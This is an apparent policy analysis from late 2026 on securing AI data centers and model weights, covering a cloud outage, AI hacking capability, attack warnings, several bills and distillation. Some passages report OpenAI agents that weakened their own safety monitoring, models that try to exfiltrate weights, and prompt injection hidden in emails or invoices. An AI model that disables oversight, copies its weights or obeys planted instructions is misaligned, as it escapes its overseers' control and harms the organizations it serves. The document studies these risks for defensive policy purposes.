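AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* traces the outage to a hidden software flaw, not the misconfiguration that Montgomery described to Congress. DynamoDB is a database that many of Amazon's other services rely on. Programs find it by looking up its network address, and automated software keeps the addresses up to date. For safety, Amazon runs three independent copies of that software, each in a different availability zone.

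On the night of October 19, one copy fell behind and wrote an old list of addresses over a newer one. Another copy was clearing out obsolete lists and deleted the old list, which was now the one in use. The database was still there, but nothing new could connect to it. The software could not correct the error, so engineers fixed it by hand.

| Pacific time | What failed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. to 2:25 a.m. | New connections to the database | Its address was missing |
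| 2:25 to 5:28 a.m. | Starting new servers | The system that manages physical servers had lost track of many of them and could not work through the backlog |
| 5:28 to 10:36 a.m. | Network connections for some new servers | Their settings arrived late because of another backlog |
| 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m. | Distribution of traffic among servers | Automatic health checks took working machines out of service |

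Engineers fixed the original fault by restoring the address after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but by Amazon's count the whole event lasted about 14 and a half hours. Repairs were slow partly because engineers had no established procedure for restarting the server management system once it was overwhelmed. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), an outside measurement, puts the disruption at more than 15 hours. Amazon did not finish repairing one data analysis service until the next morning.

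The outage affected companies including AT&T, Lyft, Signal, Coinbase and Slack. Amazon reported that its own store and subsidiaries were also affected. Some customers could not sign in to Amazon's control panel in regions outside Virginia, and for about an hour and a half some users of the analysis service could not run queries in any region. A faulty account check also prevented customers from opening support cases for almost three hours.

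Using three availability zones did not help because all three copies of the software had the same flaw, and the failure occurred when two of them interfered with each other. Separate buildings protect against a fire or a drone, but not against a mistake in software they share. Someone who gained control of that software could cause a similar failure on purpose. Montgomery argued that sabotage would have caused a longer and more damaging outage. That is plausible, because a saboteur could also obstruct the repairs, but nobody can tell from an accident how much worse sabotage would be.

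Servers that were already running kept working throughout. A training run in the region could therefore have continued if it did not need the database, but replacing a broken machine would have been difficult. Services that were adding servers to meet the morning's demand were at greater risk of disruption.

### Measured hacking skill

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organizations, because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release. Those organizations used it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software through Project Glasswing, a program that offered up to $100 million of free use.

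Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes between two steps an attacker must complete, finding a software flaw and writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw). Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploit writing, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, was modestly better than the preview.

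The evidence about finding flaws is harder to interpret. In April, 21 notable organizations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, and in May they recorded 262% more. But Project Glasswing also paid for far more searching than before, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview reported one minor flaw and four false alarms. Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was showing which suspected flaws were real and serious, which saves experts a lot of time.

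The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on attacks that take many steps. According to Epoch AI, the model completed the entire attack in a simulation called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. Quinn reported, however, that the test could not show whether Mythos Preview could meaningfully attack well-defended systems. The designers of the simulated networks deliberately included flaws for the model to find. Success on these networks suggests that a data center with ordinary weaknesses is in danger, but it is little evidence of the danger to one built to RAND's SL3 or above.

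A developer can limit who uses its own model, but anyone can download and change an open-weight model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts these models six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities as of October 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months for two recent Chinese models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

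A downloadable model might match Mythos Preview in October or November 2026, six or seven months after April. That estimate could be too early, because Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend. If open models stay six to seven months behind the trend, they would reach Mythos Preview's level around May or June 2027. Either way, restricting the release gave defenders limited time to repair their systems. Amazon's cloud business, which supplies much of Anthropic's computing power, was among the defenders that used the model, and said it helped find ways to strengthen some of Amazon's best-tested code.

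Epoch AI also found that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could exploit the delay between a fix and its delivery to users. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before it ships the update, and the model turned published fixes into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. That is the entire budget of RAND's weakest grade of attacker. RAND's 2024 estimates of what each grade can afford therefore need revising, but the figure does not mean that amateurs can now do what RAND expected of states, because a flaw is much easier to exploit when the fix shows where it is. Installing updates within about two weeks, which RAND considered enough for SL1, now looks slow for any system that can be reached from the internet.

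### Attacks with AI in the autumn of 2026

By late 2026, there was evidence of criminals and spies using AI models in cyberattacks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents, according to CyberScoop's November article *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. The agency found that the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper to run, but used no new methods. It judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

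A week later, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reported "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organizations. These frameworks are software packages, such as ARTEX, in which AI agents carry out stages of an attack. Like the British agency, CISA concluded that the techniques and weaknesses are not new, but that attackers can try more of them against more organizations. A spokesperson would not tell Greig how many federal agencies were affected (*CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, 2026).

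On December 5 the FBI warned that such campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. Both American agencies use "super intelligence" to mean AI. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that an executive order requires the term, so it does not imply that the attackers have a superhuman system. The FBI did not name the attackers or the agencies they targeted.

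None of these descriptions mentions data centers specifically. Some operators may well be among the victims, since data centers fall partly within two critical infrastructure sectors, but the warnings are not evidence that AI has been used to steal a model or stop a training run. They also include no total that would show how fast the problem is growing. Part of the recorded increase may come from better detection. The FBI had published a guide to recognizing ARTEX on November 13, and the tool sometimes leaves its own name in the traffic it sends, although attacks are harder to count when the attacker removes the name.

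The FBI's advice applies to most routes into a data center. It tells organizations to keep cloud administration, device management and backup systems off the open internet, and to list all supplier portals and forgotten applications that outsiders can reach. AI attackers quickly combine several small mistakes to gain full control, so the bureau recommends fixing mistakes that could lead to something valuable before those with the highest severity scores.

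It also recommends automatic containment, because a person may be too slow to cancel a stolen credential or disconnect a machine. This is sensible for systems that hold model weights, which a thief could copy over a fast link in a few minutes. For a service that must stay available, however, automatic containment could disconnect too many working machines. During Amazon's outage, automatic health checks removed so many working machines that engineers had to switch off part of the system. Amazon then planned to limit how much capacity one such system can remove when checks fail. Data centers that automate their defenses could use a similar limit and reserve the fastest cutoffs for the machines that hold the weights.

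### AI agents on the inside

AI labs now let their agents write code and run experiments on the systems that hold their models. These agents have valid credentials, so they resemble employees more than intruders. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had described agents treating routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

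An outsider may also manipulate an organization's own AI agent. The FBI warns that attackers can hide instructions in an email, invoice or customer request, and that an AI tool that reads the message may carry them out. It advises organizations to design such tools so that they cannot change records or system settings without a person's approval. Under this rule, a data center agent that reads maintenance tickets should not be able to adjust the cooling on its own. The rule reduces the time that agents save, but it resembles the two-person approval that RAND and the SL5 standard require of employees for the most sensitive operations.

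### Warner's bill to update the sector plans

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, cited Mythos when he introduced the *Combat Emerging Threats to Critical Infrastructure Act of 2026* (S. 4728; U.S. Senate, 2026) on June 10, 2026. The bill is meant to update the security plans that set out how the government helps each of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors manage its risks.

CISA would have one year from enactment to update all 16 plans, together with the agencies responsible for the sectors. It would then have to reassess and reissue them at least every two years, and send each new version to Congress within 30 days. *Warner Introduces Bill to Update Our Country’s Cybersecurity Plans* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, gives the first deadline as nine months, but the text of the bill and Nextgov/FCW's *Warner proposes overhaul of critical infrastructure cyber plans as AI threats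 rise* both give it as one year.

NSM-22, the 2024 memorandum on critical infrastructure, already called for updates every two years, but CISA and the other agencies have not kept to that schedule. The bill would make the schedule law, which is close to what Montgomery asked Congress for in April. The bill sets no penalty for missing a deadline and provides no money, and CISA would do much of the work while still filling vacancies.

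The bill does not mention data centers or give them their own plan. They would come under the plans for communications and information technology, and the plans for energy and water would cover the utilities they depend on. The bill lists the 16 sectors individually, so if the president later created a sector for data centers, the bill would not require CISA to write a plan for it.

One clause comes closer to AI data centers. It would require every plan to address sabotage and other malicious activity against AI systems that a critical infrastructure operator uses, including their training data and "training or inference computing environments". If a hospital or power company relies on a model, the clause would therefore cover the rented servers that run it. Theft could count as "malicious activity", but the rest of the wording mainly concerns tampering and disruption, and copying a model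 does not impair it. An unreleased model that only its developer uses would be covered only if the developer counts as a critical infrastructure operator.

The plans would also have to cover hacking with AI, deepfakes and the risks of cloud computing. The bill would require updates at least every two years, though CISA could make them more often. Two years is a long time for these subjects, given that AISI measured a clear change in how far open models lag in less than a year.

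S. 4728 places no duties on data center operators. It went to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, and PolicySoup's *S. 4728 (119th) Bill Overview* still listed it there in late July. Like the other pending bills, it lapses on January 3, 2027, unless Congress enacts it first.

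## June to December 2026: Bills on stolen model weights and the 2027 defense bill

On June 2, 2026, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), or S. 4656. It would require some of the military's AI suppliers to tell the Pentagon when someone steals model weights or tries to. The bill addresses theft much more directly than Warner's bill on sector plans, introduced eight days later, which would cover the theft of a model only if CISA read "malicious activity" broadly. S. 4656 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, and it lapses on January 3, 2027, unless Congress enacts it, alone or as part of a larger bill.

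### What counts as an incident in S. 4656

The bill defines seven kinds of "covered incident".

| Incident | First report due |
|---|---|
| Theft of model weights or unauthorized access to them, including credible evidence of attempts | 72 hours after discovery |
| Attempts by a foreign adversary to get sensitive information, systems or intellectual property related to AI, for example through an employee | 72 hours |
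| A compromised supplier of software, hardware, cloud services or data, if it could affect a model provided to the Pentagon | 72 hours |
| Poisoned training data, or unauthorized changes to checkpoints, safety filters, monitoring systems and similar parts | 72 hours |
| Discovery of a serious vulnerability, back door or failure of access controls | 7 days |
| Worrying behavior by a model that the company has not already disclosed to the Pentagon | 7 days |
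| Any other incident that the Secretary of Defense considers important enough | None stated |

The first category includes cases in which a model "autonomously attempts to exfiltrate" weights or to break into systems that hold them, even if the attempt fails. Most security rules treat the model only as a target of theft, but an AI agent working inside a lab could also steal weights. The definition makes no exception for safety tests in which developers deliberately give a model the chance to copy itself to see whether it does. If every such test could trigger a report within three days, companies would have a reason to run fewer of them. The Pentagon could address this in the guidance, with examples, that it would have to publish within 90 days of enactment.

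The fourth category covers unauthorized changes to nine things, from training data to the software that updates a model. It applies wherever the tampering happens, so it would include poisoned text that an attacker published on the web and the developer later collected. It might also cover the case of the OpenAI agents that weakened the company's safety monitoring, though a lawyer could dispute whether a change based on misread instructions was "unauthorized". The company would probably still have had to report the incident under the sixth category, which includes deceptive behavior and unauthorized autonomous action.

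Two categories overlap, and a committee should fix this. If a company finds a flaw that would let an outsider copy its weights, that is evidence of a "material vulnerability" related to theft, which falls in the first category and has a 72-hour deadline. The flaw is also a vulnerability that could permit "extraction", which falls in the fifth category and has a one-week deadline. A cautious company would meet the shorter deadline.

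The bill omits or only partly covers other harms. An employee who takes secret training methods to an American competitor would not trigger a report, because the first category covers only weights and the second applies only if a foreign adversary is involved, a term the bill does not define. Only the category on suppliers mentions availability, so an ordinary power cut or cooling failure would not count, however long it stopped the Pentagon's service.

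### Who would have to report

The reporting duty applies to companies that develop or provide a "frontier" model to the Defense Department under a contract. A model is frontier if the Secretary designates it as significant for national security because of its scale, capability, use or potential for misuse. The duty would apply to no company until the Secretary designated a model, and the bill sets no deadline for the first designation and no measurable threshold, such as the computing power used in training.

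Once a company is covered, however, the rule would apply to far more than what it sells to the military. The Pentagon would have to put a clause in the company's contracts requiring it to report incidents involving any AI model or system that it develops, trains, fine-tunes, hosts or provides. A developer that sells the Pentagon one designated model would therefore also have to report the theft of an unreleased model it had never offered for sale. Section 1513 of the 2026 defense law seems not to cover that unreleased model. The rule would apply wherever the stolen copy was kept, including at a rented site that serves only the public. Only the supply-chain category is narrower, as it is limited to incidents that could affect a model or system provided to the Pentagon.

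The bill's reporting requirement does not clearly cover the owners of the buildings. A cloud company that offers a designated model to the Pentagon through its own platform would probably have to report. But a company that only rents servers to the developer does not provide a model, and neither does the landlord who employs the guards. The bill doesn't require contractors to include the clause in their contracts with these companies. A developer can report a break-in at a rented site only if the operator tells it, which still depends on their private contract.

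New contracts would have to include the clause starting 30 days after enactment, and the Pentagon would have 90 days to add it to existing ones. A developer with no military contract would not have to file any reports.

### Deadlines and penalties

The 72 hours start when the company discovers the incident, which may be long after it began. The Secretary then has seven days to notify the Armed Services committees of both chambers. Congress would learn of a theft within 10 days of its discovery, and of a vulnerability or worrying behavior within 14.

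That is quick enough to matter in a slow theft. In the earlier example, a thief who compressed a model to 144 GB and moved 100 kilobytes per second needed 17 days. If the company noticed on day five, the Pentagon would know by day eight and Congress by day 15, before the thief could finish, though the company would presumably cut the connection long before then. Over a fast network link, stealing the same file would take about two minutes, and the report could only help other potential victims.

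The required description of how the attacker got in would be the most useful part for them. The Secretary must pass each report to several military offices, U.S. Cyber Command and the NSA's AI Security Center, which is already supposed to advise developers on such threats. But the bill does not require anyone to warn other companies. CISA and the FBI are not listed as recipients, though the Secretary may add other agencies. A data center company might have to report the same intrusion again under CISA's incident rule, since S. 4656 leaves all other reporting duties in place.

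The bill specifies no penalty for failing to report. Because the duty would be a contract term, the Pentagon could presumably use its ordinary remedies, such as withholding payment or ending the contract. These remedies work poorly when the Pentagon depends on a model that only one company makes. The bill offers no legal immunity to companies that report, but it requires procedures to protect trade secrets and details of vulnerabilities, and it preserves any legal privileges the company already has.

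The requirement could produce too many reports because the category on foreign adversaries has no minimum level of seriousness. A single deceptive email from a foreign intelligence service could qualify if the company recognized its origin. The Secretary would have to notify Congress of each incident, and a serious theft might get lost among hundreds of failed attempts. The Pentagon's guidance must explain what makes an incident "material or reportable", but it is unclear how far guidance can narrow a statutory definition.

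The draft also contains a small mistake. The deadline for notifying Congress refers to reports under subsection (b), which covers guidance, but companies file their reports under subsection (c). Taken literally, the text would start the Secretary's seven-day deadline when the department itself discovers an incident, but not when a contractor reports one.

Most of S. 4656 deals with subjects other than incident reporting. It would ban using AI to select nuclear targets, restrict autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and require senior officials to approve the riskiest military uses. Those parts are likely to be more controversial than the reporting section. A sponsor who mainly wanted the reports could offer the reporting section separately as an amendment to a defense bill.

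### Harrigan's amendment on advanced AI

Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed an amendment two weeks later. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated June 16, would have expanded the duties of the Pentagon's chief AI official. It covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as systems that match or exceed human experts across a wide variety of fields, including cyberattack, research and self-improvement.

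Three of the new duties concern theft. The first requires a strategy to protect model weights, "core insights" and other sensitive technical information from well-funded adversaries, including states. This is broader than the theft category in S. 4656, which covers only weights. It is also consistent with RAND's finding that a company can lose much of its lead if its techniques are stolen.

The second is a plan to limit the spread of AI systems that would pose a grave threat if an adversary acquired or stole them. The Pentagon would have to review how the Energy Department handles "Restricted Data", the legal category for information about nuclear weapons. This information is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person produces it and no official has classified it. If Congress applied the same principle to AI, a company's weights could become a government secret as soon as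 training ended. Employees without a clearance could then no longer work with them, which could be a problem for leading labs because they depend on many foreign researchers. The amendment only says the Pentagon might draw on these practices, and it would not have given the Pentagon any power over private models.

The third is a study of whether to create "a centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to develop AGI or similar systems. It would cover the project's size, location, staff and chain of command, its digital and physical security, and its defenses against Chinese and other spies. The House's Advanced AI Security Readiness Act would have the NSA study a similar question. Harrigan's version has a clear weakness, since the Pentagon would be judging the value of a project it would lead. Even so, the study could produce figures missing from the debate about SL5, such as how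 many people the site would need.

None of these tasks had its own deadline. Within 180 days, the Pentagon would have had to set milestones and report on how it was organizing the work, followed by annual reports. It would also have exchanged staff with leading AI labs for at least 90 days at a time. Officials would have learned how labs currently protect their models, but more people would have known those protections well enough to betray them.

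The Pentagon already had a committee for part of this work. According to the legal research group LawAI, the 2026 defense law created an AI Futures Steering Committee to prepare the department for advanced AI and AGI. Its leaders, the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, both outrank the official Harrigan wanted to put in charge.

Harrigan's amendment would have added a section at the end of title II, subtitle B of the House defense bill. The version that House leaders released on December 8 has no such section in that subtitle, so the amendment did not survive in the form he proposed. Parts of it may still appear elsewhere in the bill or under a new name, since negotiators sometimes move or rewrite provisions.

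### The defense bill for 2027

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the 2027 NDAA, H.R. 8800, in early June. Picon and Davidson (2026), in *House panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA*, reported that the committee voted down data center amendments before approving the bill. Its cyber subcommittee had emphasized speed, and the committee's print of the subcommittee's proposals includes a "Rapid Deployment Framework" for AI models as section 1512. This is separate from section 1512 of the 2026 law, which is about securing the Pentagon's AI.

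By October 15 the full House had passed its version of the 2027 defense bill, while the Senate's version, S. 4784, had cleared only the Armed Services Committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke 2026). The Senate committee wanted software to be bought faster and with less bureaucracy. Both aims are compatible with strict security, but they add to the pressure on the officials writing the standards that section 1513 requires.

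On December 8 the House committee released the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which reflects negotiations between the House and Senate. Several of its nine divisions have little to do with the military, including one on forests and one on water projects. Division F is the Intelligence Authorization Act for 2027, the annual law that sets policy for the spy agencies.

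One AI security measure that survived is section 234, a pilot program on automated "data security posture management" for AI systems. Such software searches an organization's computers for sensitive data, shows who can access each copy and flags poorly protected ones. It is well suited to finding a forgotten model checkpoint on an unmonitored server, one of the weaknesses RAND had warned about. It does not prevent theft by someone who is allowed to open the file, and pilot programs are small.

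Other sections are less closely related. Section 216 would write the Pentagon's research security program into permanent law. Section 219 covers protecting weapons from hackers. Section 113, which falls under Army programs, covers standards for autonomous weapons that protect against small drones. It does not help owners of private data centers, who are still not allowed to shoot drones down.

The AI measures that drew the most attention limit China's access to chips. In July, lawmakers moved to add three of them to the NDAA, the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The December text would further restrict China's access to AI chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Export controls limit what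 a thief can do with stolen weights, because a model needs chips to run, though they do not protect the data center itself. The effect is limited, since running a model for a small group of spies or hackers takes far fewer chips than training it did.

The House also addressed military data centers in its annual defense spending bill, which is separate from the NDAA. In June, appropriators added language requiring scrutiny of data centers that companies propose to build on military bases (Picon 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*). The scrutiny could be a useful check on the base leases that President Trump's 2025 permitting order encouraged, because the order set no security standard for tenants. But in December, House appropriators introduced a stopgap to fund the government until March 19, 2027, so a final decision on full-year spending may have to wait.

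The NDAA was not yet law on December 9. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, reported that the House Rules Committee planned to take up the 4,110-page bill that day. The Senate had released its own version on December 8, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

The chambers also disagreed about how to pass the bill. The House kept it separate from the stopgap funding bill, while Senate Majority Leader John Thune wanted to combine the two with other legislation before government funding ran out on December 11. Combining them would tie the defense bill to an unrelated dispute. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that senators were considering limiting funds for offensive operations against Iran, a restriction that House Republicans and the president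 might refuse.

If Congress does not finish the NDAA by January 3, even that bill will have to start again in the new Congress. Democrats will then control the House, which may help the Democrats there who sponsored the smaller data center bills.

### Copying a model through its answers

S. 4656 and Harrigan's amendment both address the theft of the weights file or secret knowledge. A rival can also copy much of what a model does by asking it questions and training another model on the answers, which is called distillation. RAND included methods of this kind among its 38 attack vectors. A separate bill on distillation, introduced in October 2026, also lapses on January 3 unless Congress enacts it.

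The rival first collects *N* pairs of questions and answers from the original model. It then adjusts its own model, called the student, to make those answers as likely as possible. In mathematical terms, it minimizes

L(θ) = −(1/N) × Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

Here xᵢ is a question, yᵢ is the original model's answer, θ stands for the student's weights, and p is the probability that the student would give the same answer. As L falls, the student's answers become more like the original's. The student can learn more from each answer if the service also reveals the probabilities the original assigned to other possible words, which is one reason for a company to keep those probabilities private.

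Suppose a rival wants a million answers of 1,000 tokens each. At about four bytes per token, the answers take up 4 GB, or 0.4% of the size of the 1 TB model in the earlier example. The service in that example, which sends its users 4 MB per second, sends that much text every 17 minutes. If the rival spreads the work over 1,000 accounts and 30 days, each account asks about 33 questions a day, no more than a busy office worker might. At $10 per million tokens, the answers would cost $10,000.

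Better security at the building does not prevent distillation, because the weights never leave and the company itself sends the data to paying customers. Guards, shielded rooms and confidential computing have no break-in to detect. An upload limit would help only if it were low enough to cut off real users too. Even the limit RAND suggested for SL4, 50 GB a year for a model of this size, would let out the million answers 12 times over. The check that Rinberg and colleagues proposed would pass all of them, since it looks for answers the model would not have given, and these are genuine. An SL5 site would stop distillation by outsiders, but only because it has no public users.

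Defenses therefore must be built into the service that customers use. A company can verify its customers' identities, look for groups of accounts that ask similar questions, limit how much each account may ask, and hide the model's intermediate reasoning. All of these measures inconvenience honest customers to some extent, and a patient rival can open more accounts.

Distillation is less useful to a rival than theft. The rival must already have a capable model, and needs chips and engineers to train it further. That model learns only from answers to the questions the rival thought to ask. Stolen weights give the thief the whole model at once, including abilities the developer has blocked in the public service.

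Distillation is harder to legislate against than burglary because it has many legitimate uses. Developers distill their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Users also publish chatbot answers on the web, where other developers may collect them for training without knowing their origin. A workable law has to distinguish these cases from a rival's use of thousands of fake accounts to collect answers, perhaps by focusing on deception or breach of the service's terms. Such a law would be difficult to enforce against a rival abroad that has no US business to lose.

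S. 4656 might already require a developer to report distillation by a foreign adversary. The category on theft would not apply, because distillation does not give anyone the weights. But the category on foreign adversaries covers attempts to acquire intellectual property by "deceptive means", which seems to fit a state that uses false accounts. The developer would have to know, or at least strongly suspect, who was using the accounts.

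### Whom each approach reaches

Guidance, contract terms and mandates can all contain the same security measures and differ mainly in who has to follow them. Any developer can use the NSA's guidance under section 6601, but none has to. Contract standards under section 1513 will bind companies that supply AI to the Pentagon. A general mandate would bind every company above some threshold, but none of the three bills, S. 4656, S. 4728 and H.R. 8711 (the House bill that would have CISA list critical data centers), would impose one. The closest the federal government has come to a general mandate was President Biden's revoked order on federal land, which would have bound only the companies that leased the land.

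Unlike security standards, incident reporting rules don't specify how a company must protect anything. The table compares what reporting and security standards might have done in past cases, assuming the rule applied to the company involved at the time.

| Past case | Reporting under S. 4656 | Security standards like those in section 1513 |
|---|---|---|
| The leak of Meta's Llama, 2023 | A report within three days of discovery, but too late to recover the file | Little effect unless they restricted sharing with outside researchers |
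| The attacks on Ray software, 2024 | A report if intruders reached weights or affected a model provided to the Pentagon | Could have limited the damage through monitoring and access controls |
| The Google engineer who took trade secrets to Chinese firms | A report only if a foreign adversary was behind it | Could have made copying harder |
| Amazon's outage, October 2025 | None, as no one had compromised anything | None, unless the Pentagon added rules on outages |
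| The drone strikes in the Gulf, March 2026 | Unclear, because a destroyed server may not be a "compromised" one | Little, since no fence stops a military drone |
| OpenAI's agents weakening its monitoring, 2026 | A report within 72 hours or seven days | Could have required a person's approval for such changes |

Standards work better than reporting against ordinary break-ins and careless insiders. Reporting is more useful where nobody yet knows the right protection, as with the behavior of AI agents, because officials can hardly write a detailed rule for incidents they have never heard about.

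Reports would also help show whether thefts are as common as the insiders who spoke to Harris and Harris claimed. If companies have been hiding thefts, a reporting duty would alert the Pentagon and two congressional committees to at least some of those thefts. The public might never see the reports, and thefts that companies failed to detect would remain unknown.

A June 2026 House draft, the Great American AI Act, would extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through fiscal year 2035, as GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported. Two industry witnesses had asked for this renewal in April. It would preserve legal protections for companies that share information about threats, but sharing would remain voluntary. A company is most likely to use these protections to warn others about an attack it stopped, and least likely to use them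 after its own best model has been stolen.

*Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) described the same draft as a bipartisan proposal that would let federal law override state AI laws for three years. If the override covered any state rules on protecting or reporting on models, developers without federal contracts could be freed from duties that no federal law replaces.

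A federal mandate is the only one of these approaches that would apply to a developer that has a very valuable model but does not want military contracts. It would also be the hardest to get right, because Congress would have to choose a level of security on which RAND's experts disagreed, and an agency would need inspectors who understand both AI chips and foreign espionage. A strict rule could push developers off commercial clouds, while a lenient one would give companies a certificate to show customers without protecting their models from theft by a state.

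Congress could start with a reporting duty for all leading developers, which would cost them far less than new buildings. It could take most of the definitions from S. 4656 and base the duty on a model's capabilities instead of on a military contract. The reports would show which weaknesses attackers use, and a later mandate could concentrate on those.
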